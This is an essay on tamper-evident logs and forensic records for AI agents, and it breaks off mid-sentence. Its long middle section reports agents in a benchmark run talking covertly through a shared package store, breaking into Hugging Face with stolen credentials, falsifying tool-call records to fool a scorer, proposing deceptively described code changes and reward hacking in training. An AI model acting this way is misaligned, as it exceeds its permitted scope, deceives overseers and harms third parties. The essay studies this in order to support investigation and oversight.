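The fifth leaf has no partner, so it joins at the top. This is the rule in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes its tree as essentially the one Crosby and Wallach proposed, except in how it handles an incomplete set of leaves. The design also puts one byte in front of the data for leaves and a different byte in front of the data for inner nodes, so that nobody can pass off one kind as the other.

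Suppose an auditor holds the root and wants to know whether the draft is in the log. The shop gives her the draft and three hashes: L_4, N_12 and L_5. She hashes the draft to get L_3, combines it with L_4 to get N_34, combines that with N_12 to get N_1234, and combines that with L_5 to get the root. If her result matches the root she holds, the draft was in the log in exactly this form. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. They take up 96 bytes here, and the shop does not have to send her the other four entries.

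The saving is small for five entries, but it grows quickly. Each level of the tree halves what remains, so doubling the log adds only one hash to the inclusion proof. For a log with 2^20 entries, a little over a million, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A hash chain of the same length would need about half a million hashes on average, or nearly 17 megabytes. Zhang reports proofs of 448 bytes for a PunkGo log of 10,000 entries, which matches the 14 hashes the formula predicts.

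A consistency proof shows that an older log is the beginning of the newer one, so the earlier entries haven't been changed or removed. Inclusion proofs alone can't show this, because the shop could rewrite the whole log, compute a new root and supply valid inclusion proofs for the new version.

Suppose the witness stored a checkpoint after the third entry, when the root was H(N_12 || L_3). The log now has five entries and a new root, and the shop sends four hashes: N_12, L_3, L_4 and L_5. The witness recomputes the old root from N_12 and L_3, and the new root from all four hashes. If both match, the first three entries are the same in both versions. If the shop had edited the draft after the checkpoint, the draft's leaf hash would have changed, and the shop could not pass both checks. The new hash would give the wrong old root, and the original hash would give the wrong new root. Laurie and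 colleagues put the maximum length of a consistency proof at log2(n) + 1 hashes, with the logarithm rounded up. For the log of 2^20 entries, that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core with 2009 hardware, and 10,500 when they moved the digital signatures elsewhere. Few shops would need either rate to log an assistant's activity.

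### Who checks the checkpoints

According to Crosby and Wallach, a log that nobody audits is not tamper-evident, whatever its structure. If an operator knows that nobody will examine a given checkpoint, it can change the events that only this checkpoint covers. Each checkpoint must therefore have some chance of being examined. A small chance is enough to catch an operator that tampers often, but will probably miss one that alters a single conversation. Suppose auditors examine one checkpoint in ten at random, and each change can be detected only through its own checkpoint. A single change will escape detection nine times in ten, but fifty changes will all escape only about once in two hundred.

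The operator can also keep two logs. It could show the customer one in which the review caused the refusal, and the regulator another in which the customer typed the slur. Each log would have its own checkpoints, and all its proofs would be valid. Laurie and colleagues warn that a log's operator can defeat the auditing in Certificate Transparency by showing different clients different views of the log, and they conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedy out of their specification and defer it to other work.

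The usual remedy is for recipients to compare their checkpoints. The customer and the regulator would find that they hold different roots for logs of the same size, which no consistency proof could reconcile. Crosby and Wallach suggest that clients send their checkpoints to several auditors, at least one of whom must be honest, or that the operator make each checkpoint public.

A witness can compare checkpoints on everyone's behalf. In a draft submitted to the IETF, Mih (2026) describes a witness that receives signed checkpoints from the operator, checks that each is consistent with the earlier ones from the same log, and keeps or countersigns them. If the customer accepts only countersigned checkpoints, the shop cannot show her a private version of the log without the witness's help. If she requires signatures from several witnesses, the shop would need help from all of them.

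### Timestamps, witnesses and blockchains

The shop can fix a checkpoint outside its own systems in three main ways, and each asks the customer to trust somebody different.

A timestamping authority receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. The customer has to trust the authority's clock and its protection of the signing key. The signature shows that the data existed by the stated time but, as Brömme stresses, it doesn't show when the shop created the data. If the shop rewrites the draft a week after the complaint, it can get a valid timestamp for the new version, but the date will be a week late. The late date exposes the shop only if the customer knows to expect an earlier one. An ordinary timestamping authority also doesn't compare submissions, so a shop that prepared two versions on the day could have both stamped.

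A customer who relies on a witness has to trust that it has not colluded with the shop or lost the checkpoints. Unlike the timestamping authority, the witness compares each checkpoint with the previous one. But someone has to run the witness, and the customer and the shop must both accept whoever does.

A public blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain, which makes old entries very hard to change. Anchoring means writing a checkpoint to this ledger. The customer then has to trust that the network will keep running and that its history will stay fixed, but doesn't have to trust any particular company. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compare five options, from no anchor to a blockchain, and argue that only the blockchain works for two parties who have not agreed beforehand on whom to trust.

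This is true of where the checkpoint is stored, but some agreement is still necessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier must know which blockchain program and which sender belong to the log. The shop would publish these details elsewhere, perhaps in a signed document. If it gave the customer one set and the regulator another, it could again keep two logs, each properly anchored. The blockchain also holds only the checkpoint, so the customer still needs the record and its proof. If the shop has lost or withheld them, the anchor shows that a log existed but not what was in it.

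An anchor's position on the blockchain is also weak evidence of the order of events. Brömme notes that it may reflect fees, batching or network delays. The shop needs sequence numbers or a hash chain inside its own log to show that the filter ran before the reply went out.

Most organisations would not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that hash chains with write-once storage are enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping authority or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. Their strongest case for a blockchain is a dispute between two organisations whose agents worked together, when neither will accept the other's records.

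### What Agent Flight Recorder measured

Agent Flight Recorder combines most of these methods and measures what each one adds. The system intercepts an agent's tool calls and writes one record per action. The record's eight fields hold much the same information as the entries for the boots exchange, but they store the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran.

The recorder stores the content of each action separately from a small record that contains the content's hash, and only the small records enter the chain. It builds a Merkle tree from each batch of 100 records, then hashes the tree's root, M_t, with the previous batch's result, R_(t−1), to get R_t = H(M_t || R_(t−1)). If somebody removes a whole batch, the hash for the next batch no longer matches. The only summary of the log's contents written to the blockchain is the 32-byte R_t, along with a pointer to the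 previous batch.

Bindschaedler and colleagues ran five versions of the system on synthetic logs of 10,000 events, each version with one more layer than the last. They then edited, deleted or swapped events at ten positions. They also tested forks, in which two histories share a beginning and then diverge.

| Version | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
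|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 0.03 ms | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| With the eight fields | 6.0 µs | 0.01 ms | 476 | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 0.08 ms | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain anchoring | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The headline claim is that it adds this much, but a plain log already takes 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Either way, the delay is negligible. The one event in a hundred that closes a batch takes about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign the blockchain transaction, which a business could do in the background. When Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 38 events from five real runs of a programming agent, the full system took about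 14 microseconds longer per event than plain logging.

The hash chain missed one position in ten because the last event has no successor, as in the boots example. The 90 and 100 per cent detection rates come from tests in which an attacker changed an event but left the other hashes as they were. An operator rewriting the log would recompute those hashes. The fork test is closer to that case, and in it the hash chain and the Merkle trees detected nothing until the system had an anchor outside the operator's control. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test a witness or a timestamping authority, so the results show the value of an outside anchor rather than of a blockchain in particular.

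Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network but assumed the prices, so the ratio between the two figures is more informative than either amount. Larger batches cost less but leave records unprotected for longer. At one event per second, someone would have up to 100 seconds to rewrite the newest records before a batch of 100 is anchored. Batches of 1,000 would cut the cost on the cheaper network to about 23 cents but extend that window to nearly 17 minutes. Either window is short enough when a complaint arrives days later, but an intruder who wants to hide a break-in will act within minutes, possibly before a batch of 1,000 is anchored.

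An operator can also widen the gap on purpose by anchoring late, and detecting the delay requires an outside observer. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no record to anchor.

### Which mechanism works against whom

The table covers changes to entries already in the log. For mechanisms that rely on checkpoints, timestamps or anchors, it covers only entries made before the latest one, and its results hold only if somebody makes the comparison. "Outsider" means an intruder who has taken over the logging machine, and "agent" means one whose tools can write to the log files.

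| Mechanism | Outsider | Agent | Administrator | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage, governance mode | Prevents, unless a stolen login can bypass the lock | Prevents, unless its credentials can bypass the lock | No protection if the administrator has the bypass permission | No protection |
| Write-once storage, compliance mode | Prevents, unless a stolen login can delete the account | Prevents | Prevents, short of deleting the account | Prevents, short of deleting the account |
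| Hash chain or Merkle tree alone | Detects, unless the intruder recomputes the hashes | Detects, unless the agent recomputes the hashes | Detects, unless the administrator recomputes the hashes | No protection |
| Keys that change after every entry | Detects changes to entries from before the break-in | Detects, unless the agent can read the current key | Detects, unless the administrator kept an old key | No protection if the operator kept the first key |
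| Hash chain or tree with trusted timestamps | Detects, if the original timestamp survives | Detects, if the original timestamp survives | Detects, if the original timestamp survives | Detects backdating only |
| Hash chain or tree with an outside witness | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects, unless the witness colludes |
| Hash chain or tree with blockchain anchoring | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects, if everyone checks the same blockchain program and sender |

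## The case for preserving raw reasoning for investigators

A hash chain with an outside witness protects whatever the shop records, but the shop still has to decide whether to record the reasoning trace. The five entries for the boots exchange show that the slur came from a review, but not why the model copied it. The model may have failed to recognise the word as a slur, or it may have recognised it and quoted it anyway because the system prompt asked for reviews word for word. Both runs would leave the same five entries, but the first calls for better screening of reviews and the second for a change to one line of the prompt. An investigator could find that line in the stored prompt but couldn't tell from the entries whether it had any effect, which the reasoning trace might show.

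Reasoning traces are worth keeping because they can show how a system interpreted its task, which a record of its actions may not reveal. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, call these traces the closest approximation to an agent's intent that an examiner can recover. Critics doubt that the traces reliably report how a model reached its answer, but an investigator can check them against the system's actions, as she would any other statement.

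Another reason to keep raw reasoning is that nobody knows before an incident which detail will matter. Structured fields answer only the questions somebody thought of in advance, and a summary keeps only what seemed important at the time of writing. With the raw trace, an organization can fill in a new field or write a new summary years later, using details that the original fields left out. Supporters of this position can concede that nobody will ever read most of the traces, because the few that matter can't be told apart from the rest when they are recorded.

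### What each company could reconstruct

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best test of this argument so far, because people published accounts of it both before and after outside investigators read the raw reasoning.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through one specified vulnerability and prove its success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of secret data. Some tasks were impossible because the specified vulnerability gave no way to reach the flag. Agents in separate sandboxes, with no approved way to communicate, found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and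 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face investigated the attack as its victim. Its staff recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, according to the company's technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. They took these from the agent's logs on a code sandbox and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters covering four and a half days, according to another extract, which skybrian posted online in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. This detail let the company follow the break-in closely, but it had to infer the agent's purpose. It concluded that the agent expected to find the benchmark's solutions at Hugging Face and broke in to steal them. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not even have considered this cheating.

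OpenAI had the records of the runs. Its technical report traces the agents' path from 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset to code running on 41 of the company's production workers and the download of four private code repositories. Matching credentials linked the two companies' cases. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Ordinary records could therefore largely establish who carried out the attack and how.

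### The terms of access

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They took no payment but accepted credits for OpenAI's models, and used about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. These included what the agents' reasoning was, whether the agents tried to conceal their actions and how they worked together. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective and how well the company had handled the incident. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They also could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI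 could remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues admit they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators' main evidence, besides a copy of the message board, was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and raw reasoning from one agent's run. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

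OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. From these, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", which recurred in the messages and reasoning, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates from the first set. The investigators learned only then that PHASEONE was an agent's name, usually referring to one that was assigning work to hundreds of others. If OpenAI had kept only the transcripts that looked like an intrusion, the investigators might never have corrected their mistake.

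### What the reasoning showed about motive

Wijk and colleagues disagree with Hugging Face about the purpose of the attack. They think the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that would score them, and only secondarily to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, so they already had the answers. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and in their reasoning they took for granted that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face that would show how this check worked. OpenAI had not implemented the check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the computed flag.

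The agents may have stolen the private benchmark data to find answers or to get past a check they only imagined, and the two motives call for different remedies. If they wanted answers, the developer should put the answers out of reach. If they were trying to get past an imagined check, removing the impossible tasks and telling the agents accurately how scoring works would probably help more. A log designed in June is unlikely to have had a field for what an agent believed about its scorer.

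The example is weaker than it appears, because the agents also discussed the scorer on the message board. A complete record of their messages would have revealed much of the motive, and it is hard to say how much an investigator would have missed by reading the messages alone. Access to the reasoning also did not produce agreement. OpenAI had the same traces and more, and still described the agents in its report as trying to find or steal solutions.

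The reasoning gives stronger evidence on whether the agents knew they were out of bounds. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined because they expected it to help the others on the board. This is hard to reconcile with Fortune's suggestion in July.

Raw reasoning also explains some actions that would otherwise mislead investigators. One agent set up a script to report on the scoring process after its own run had ended, then deleted the script minutes before submitting its work. From the actions alone, an investigator might suspect it of destroying evidence. But in its reasoning, the agent had estimated that the script would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might pose a risk of more than 20 per cent to its own task.

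At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than a person. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" An agent that expected an investigator to read its reasoning might be less frank.

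### Going back to old traces

OpenAI's use of stored reasoning supports the claim that nobody can know in advance what to keep. After the attack, the company reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs, using searches improved with hindsight. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the internal model. In one run, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward.

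The reviews also helped explain the message board. In rare cases during training, agents had left notes in shared systems, and other agents found them and replied. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

OpenAI traces the first steps of the attack to a training run on 8 May, 73 days before it linked the attack to its agents. If it had deleted raw reasoning after 30 days, the reasoning from that run would have been gone before anyone knew to look for it.

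Stored traces did not help OpenAI stop the agents in time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The attack on Hugging Face began about two weeks later.

### Gaps in the transcripts

Even with the raw reasoning, the investigators had an incomplete record. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct them. Wijk and colleagues devised a way to estimate the missing times and checked it against the exact times of 20 tool calls, but the order of events on a busy afternoon remains approximate.

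Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been resetting to earlier states. An unknown share of the transcripts also ended too early. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts held a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They could make these estimates only because they could compare the transcripts with a second record, the board itself.

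At least 96 of the transcripts, over 7 per cent, contained falsified tool calls, in which the record of an action didn't match what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They think the true share is somewhat higher, since their automated search missed some cases they knew about, and they can't rule out subtler falsification. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both accounts can be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received.

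The agent's reasoning sometimes exposed these entries, which a seal would not have done. After one successful test, the agent noted in its reasoning that the output was fake.

### Who reads a thousand transcripts

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had contained only one million, or about 750,000 English words, one person reading 250 words a minute, 40 hours a week, would have needed more than 30 years to read them all.

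The investigators instead used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, summarise them and pick out passages for a person to check. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were themselves hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues say they had to defer substantially to the agents and expect that some errors remain.

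More worryingly, the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an inaccurate, harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated its seriousness, because other agents had approved the change.

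GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They also worried that reading the transcripts might make it more inclined to collude with the agents in them.

Hugging Face also relied on AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted detection with first revealing the attack. According to Elastic, a security software company, Hugging Face then rebuilt its timeline with its own analysis agents because the safeguards on commercial models had blocked the forensic material. Wijk and colleagues met similar blocks until OpenAI gave them access without the cyberattack filters. A company that keeps raw traces for an emergency should find out beforehand whether it has a model that can analyze them without blocking them.

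### Thirty excerpts

Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased other passages in curly brackets, with angle brackets where they weren't sure what the original meant. OpenAI also withheld some figures, such as certain agents' budgets, and some details of how it had trained and used the internal model.

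The public report still runs to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their assurance carries weight because they saw the originals and took no fee. But readers of a paraphrase cannot check its wording against the original, which matters in a dispute over motive. A paraphrase can easily lose the difference between an agent considering whether it could do something and deciding to do it.

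These terms are compatible with the case for preservation, which requires only that investigators can read the traces. Everyone else has to trust the investigators' selection, and here the developer under investigation limited how much the investigators could publish.

### What an ordinary installation leaves behind

OpenAI could supply raw reasoning because it was running its own models. Gruber and Hilgert studied a more common situation, in which an examiner has only the user's machine. They tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can send emails, control a browser and run commands. They installed it on a virtual machine and carried out one action at a time, saving a copy of the disk after each. They then compared successive copies to see which files each action had changed.

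Gruber and Hilgert recovered the most from the session transcripts, which contained the user's messages, the arguments and result of each tool call, and any reasoning the model's provider had returned. Other files held the agent's memory, scheduled tasks and backups of earlier settings. Deleting a session only renamed its transcript, so an examiner could still read it.

The program deletes runtime log files older than 24 hours, so they may be gone by the time a user complains. An examiner needs those logs to check the transcripts, since a tool call that appears in a log but not in the transcript may mean that somebody has edited the transcript.

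The transcripts held raw reasoning only if the provider returned it, and Google's Gemini, like Claude, returned readable reasoning only as summaries. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful and comprehensive, which is evidence that summaries can be enough, but an examiner who has only the summary can't tell what it leaves out.

OpenClaw also did not store the full context, meaning the instructions, memories, files and messages that the software assembled for the model before each reply. An examiner has to reconstruct it from files that may have changed since. Logs that preserve reasoning for investigators should also preserve the context, because it is hard to interpret reasoning without knowing what prompted it.

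### Why the same request leaves different traces

Digital forensics relies heavily on repetition. An examiner performs an action on a test machine, notes the traces it leaves, and looks for the same traces on the machine under investigation. With OpenClaw, this worked for configuration files and folder layout, which stayed the same across runs, but not for the agent's reasoning, choice of tools or notes to its own memory. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent might create a scheduled task or edit a file of things to check periodically.

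The researchers could not make OpenClaw behave identically twice, even when they fixed every variable under their control. They attribute this to the model's random choice of words, small differences in context as memories and files change, and outside services that return different responses at different times.

An examiner who finds no scheduled task therefore can't conclude that the user never asked for a reminder. The variation makes the original trace more valuable, because nobody can regenerate it, but also limits what an investigator can infer from it. If the shop's model reasoned that it had to quote the review exactly, this would help explain one customer's reply, but it wouldn't show that the model usually reasons that way. Gruber and Hilgert warn that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs may not yield a single explanation.

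The study covers one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and only what was on the disk. The particular files will change as the program develops, but the variation is likely to last longer because it comes largely from the language model.

### The costs

Storage is the smallest drawback of keeping raw reasoning. At about four bytes a token, a transcript of five million tokens takes up 20 megabytes, so a 32-gigabyte memory stick could hold 1,300 of them. A million would need about 20 terabytes, which any company that can pay for a million such runs could afford. The reasoning behind a single answer about boots would take up a few hundred kilobytes at most.

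Reading the traces costs far more than storing them. The $400,000 in credits paid for preliminary answers to seven questions about less than a week of activity, and OpenAI researchers also spent time explaining the data. Few companies could pay for that, and few incidents would justify it. One employee could read the trace for the boots complaint in about an hour. People who favour full retention accept that they are paying to store a lot of text in case they need a little of it, and that even after a serious incident they may have to rely on AI to find the right part.

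The archive is also dangerous to hold. Privacy and commercial secrecy are reasons to restrict who can read it, and after an attack it may contain working credentials and instructions for repeating the attack. On 19 July, agents running another of OpenAI's internal models found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. The package store wasn't an archive, but raw transcripts of the same events could hold similar material. The shop's traces would be less dangerous, though they might still contain customers' details and the slur. Encryption and a log of who opens each file would reduce the risk, but an investigation as large as METR's requires giving AI agents access to the whole archive, and the investigators can't vouch for those agents' honesty.

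## The case for structured fields in place of raw reasoning

A business can avoid most of the cost and danger of a raw archive if its software records, as each event happens, the few facts an investigator is likely to need. In the boots complaint, these might be the filter's category ("hate"), its score (0.93) and the source of the text it checked (the model's draft). People who favour structured fields would have the shop keep values like these and delete the reasoning trace, or never collect it.

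The first argument for structured fields is that a computer can search and count them. Suppose the assistant sends its stock refusal 2,000 times in a month, and the manager wants to know how often the customer had been abusive. With a field for the source of the harmful text, one query might show that 1,700 refusals came from customers' own messages and 300 from reviews, 240 of them from the same review. Taking down that review would prevent four in five of the mistaken refusals. With raw traces, somebody would have to read all 2,000 or trust a model to do it. The shop can also compare months, as long as the field's definition stays the same.

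Structured fields are also easier to disclose than raw reasoning. The shop can tell the customer that the slur came from a review without showing her the review, its author's name or the system prompt. A reasoning trace may mix these together, so someone would have to read and redact it before she could see it. A field that accepts only a few set values also can't contain anyone's address.

The shop doesn't need its provider's cooperation either, because its own harness and filter can write fields whichever model it uses.

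Supporters can reply to the objection that fields cover only foreseen questions by saying that most complaints are repetitive. People will keep asking a shop who wrote the offending text, which rule applied and whether the fault is still there. This is a good reply for routine complaints, but not for something like the attack on Hugging Face.

### Toxicity source and filtered direction

Neither "toxicity source" nor "filtered direction" is a standard field name. Existing products record parts of this information under other names.

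The toxicity source field records where harmful content entered the exchange. Its values are "user", "retrieved document", "tool result", "system prompt", "reasoning trace", "model output" and "undetermined". "Reasoning trace" and "model output" are for text that the model produced itself. If the same text appears in several places, the field should record the earliest, so the slur in the shop's draft counts as "retrieved document". The harness should write this field because it assembled the model's input and can identify the source of each part. When it can't, it should write "undetermined" so that the log doesn't contain an arbitrary value.

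A filtered direction is a line of response that the system considered or drafted and a safeguard rejected. The safeguard should write the filtered-direction field, recording the form of the rejected item, the category of rule it broke and the location of any stored copy. An investigator can then see what the system would have done without the safeguard. The field stays empty if the model raises an idea in its reasoning and drops it unprompted.

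In its mathematical sense, a "direction" is a particular pattern of change in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text it is processing. Researchers can find directions that tend to accompany hateful or dangerous content, and software can push the activations away from them before the model writes anything. A direction that the software reduces in this way is a suppressed activation direction.

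In the shop's case, the blocked draft is a rejected line of response that an investigator can read. If the software had suppressed the right direction earlier, the model might have paraphrased the review, leaving no offensive draft to read. The record would contain only a few numbers showing that the software had intervened, and nobody could tell from them what the model would otherwise have written.

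| Field | Permitted values | Written by | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity source | User, retrieved document, tool result, system prompt, reasoning trace, model output, undetermined | Harness | Where did the harmful content first enter? |
| Filtered direction | Draft reply, tool call or line of reasoning; a category from the safeguard's list; identifier of any stored copy | The safeguard that rejected it | What would the system have done without the safeguard? |
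| Suppressed activation direction | A name from a fixed list, with the measurement that triggered the intervention and its strength | Software that runs the model | Did an intervention change the model's internal state, and for which kind of harm? |

### What existing products record

The existing field closest to toxicity source is `source_type`, in Microsoft's cloud service for hosted models. Microsoft's *Create a model response* lists a result for each content-filter check, which includes this field and whether the filter blocked the content. The example values for `source_type` are prompt, response, pre_tool_call and post_tool_call. The result can also include the identifier of a tool call, which an investigator could use to find the search that returned the review.

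However, `source_type` records where the filter found the harmful text, which may not be where the text came from. The filter found the slur in the draft, so the value would be "response". A "post_tool_call" result for the review would exist only if the filter had also checked what the search returned. Microsoft offers checks on tool calls and tool responses as a preview feature, only for agents built with its own agent service. The service scans each of these points only if the operator has set up a check there, so a missing result doesn't mean the content was clean. Agents also can't yet use the setting that labels content without blocking it.

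Microsoft's older portal separates content filter results for the prompt from those for the output. According to *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, each set covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with a severity from "safe" to "high" and a flag for whether the filter removed the content. An operator can receive these labels even for severity levels it has chosen not to block. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a similar option that returns separate scores for input and output along with the response. The developer decides how to use them.

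A "safe" prompt and a "high" output would clear the customer only if the prompt contained nothing but her words. Harnesses commonly put retrieved documents into the same prompt as the user's question. A filter that scores the whole prompt would then flag it because of the review, and the customer would again appear responsible in the record.

A developer asked on Microsoft Q&A, a public help forum, what had triggered the content filter when a research model stopped partway through its work. A volunteer suggested the prompt, the model's internal reasoning or the search results, and thought the reasoning most likely, but offered no evidence. A source field recording which of these triggered the filter would have made the guess unnecessary.

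Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a related feature, distinguishes attacks in which a user tries to get around the system's rules from those in which a third party hides instructions in a document or web page. The distinction matters for blame, because someone who asks an assistant to summarise an email may not know that it contains hidden instructions. Prompt Shields would not help with the boots review, which contains a slur but no attack.

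Amazon's guardrail service returns most of the fields needed for a filter verdict. With AWS's *apply_guardrail*, the operator's software submits a text, labels it INPUT or OUTPUT, and receives the category, confidence, filter strength, action and guardrail version. The shop's verdict might read OUTPUT, HATE, HIGH, BLOCKED. For agents, AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* limits the categories to insults, hate, sexual, violence, misconduct and prompt attack.

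Amazon uses "high" for the filter's confidence that it has found the category, while Microsoft uses it for the severity of the content. A filter could have high confidence that a text contains a mild insult. An investigator who pooled records from both services without converting them would get meaningless totals.

Structured records can also contain more text than their supporters would like. Amazon's word filters return the matched text, so if the shop blocked slurs with a word list, each hit could copy the slur into the log. AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment* includes an optional field for the model's whole output. A record can identify a blocklist hit without repeating the term, as in an error message posted on Microsoft Tech Community that gives the name of the list instead. Operators should check what each field contains before assuming that a structured log is safe to share.

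Policy decision records cover actions instead of content. ai-tool-guard's *Decision Records* documents a small open-source library that checks an agent's tool calls against the operator's rules. Each check produces a record of up to twelve fields, including the verdict (allow, deny or require approval), the rules that matched and the level of risk. The documentation includes a short program that counts decisions by verdict and risk level as they arrive. If a filter later removes data from a tool's result, the record can name the removed items, such as a credit card number, without including their values. However, the documentation's audit-log example writes the record to a file before this filtering, so the file would lack those names.

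### Harmful content in reasoning traces

The toxicity source field includes the reasoning trace as a possible value because harmful text sometimes appears there and not in the answer. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, measured how often this happens. They gave each of 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts from seven public datasets of harmful requests, attempts to get around safeguards and real conversations. Two language models scored each trace and each answer separately on 20 safety principles, such as physical harm and privacy, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (a severe violation). On a sample of 80 texts, their scores agreed with those of three human annotators at least as well as the annotators' scores agreed with one another.

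The traces had a higher average severity than the answers for all 15 models, but the gaps were very small, ranging from 0.0017 points for Gemini Flash 3 to 0.0278 for Gemini Pro 3.1. These are averages over all 20 principles, most of which don't apply to a given prompt. Even the largest gap equals about half a point on one principle per prompt.

The severe cases are more informative. Li and colleagues call a case a "leak" if the trace scores at least 4 on some principle and the answer does not. In one example, a user asked how to poison someone's food. The model reasoned about dosage and how to hide the taste, then refused in its answer. In an "escape", the answer scores at least 4 and the trace does not. When a user asked for recipes that might exist in a video game, the same model reasoned harmlessly about the game's setting and then gave instructions for making a firebomb.

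Leaks, in which a severe trace preceded a mild answer, made up between 0.02 and 3.05 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. Escapes, in which a mild trace preceded a severe answer, made up between 0.03 and 1.69 per cent. The traces were therefore worse than the answers on average, but escapes were more common than leaks in 6 of the 15 models.

These figures call for some caution. Most of the datasets were built to provoke harmful responses, so an AI shop assistant would probably produce far fewer. Both judges were among the 15 models they judged. The results for Google's and Anthropic's models probably describe reasoning summaries, not raw traces.

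Still, supporters of structured fields can point to the leaks. The model with the highest rate, DeepMath-Zero-7B, produced about 1,250 of them. A business that checked only the model's answers would miss all of these and, if it kept raw traces, would unknowingly store the harmful content. If it recorded a category and severity for each trace, it could identify the harmful text and delete it. Fields would be less useful for the escapes. The scores would show that the answer was worse than the reasoning, but an investigator would need the text to see how a question about a game led to instructions for a firebomb.

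### What a record of suppressed directions could contain

Li and colleagues also built a method for suppressing harmful directions. They didn't design it as a logging system, but it produces measurements that a log could store. It prepares one direction for each of the 20 principles and then decides which to use for each prompt:

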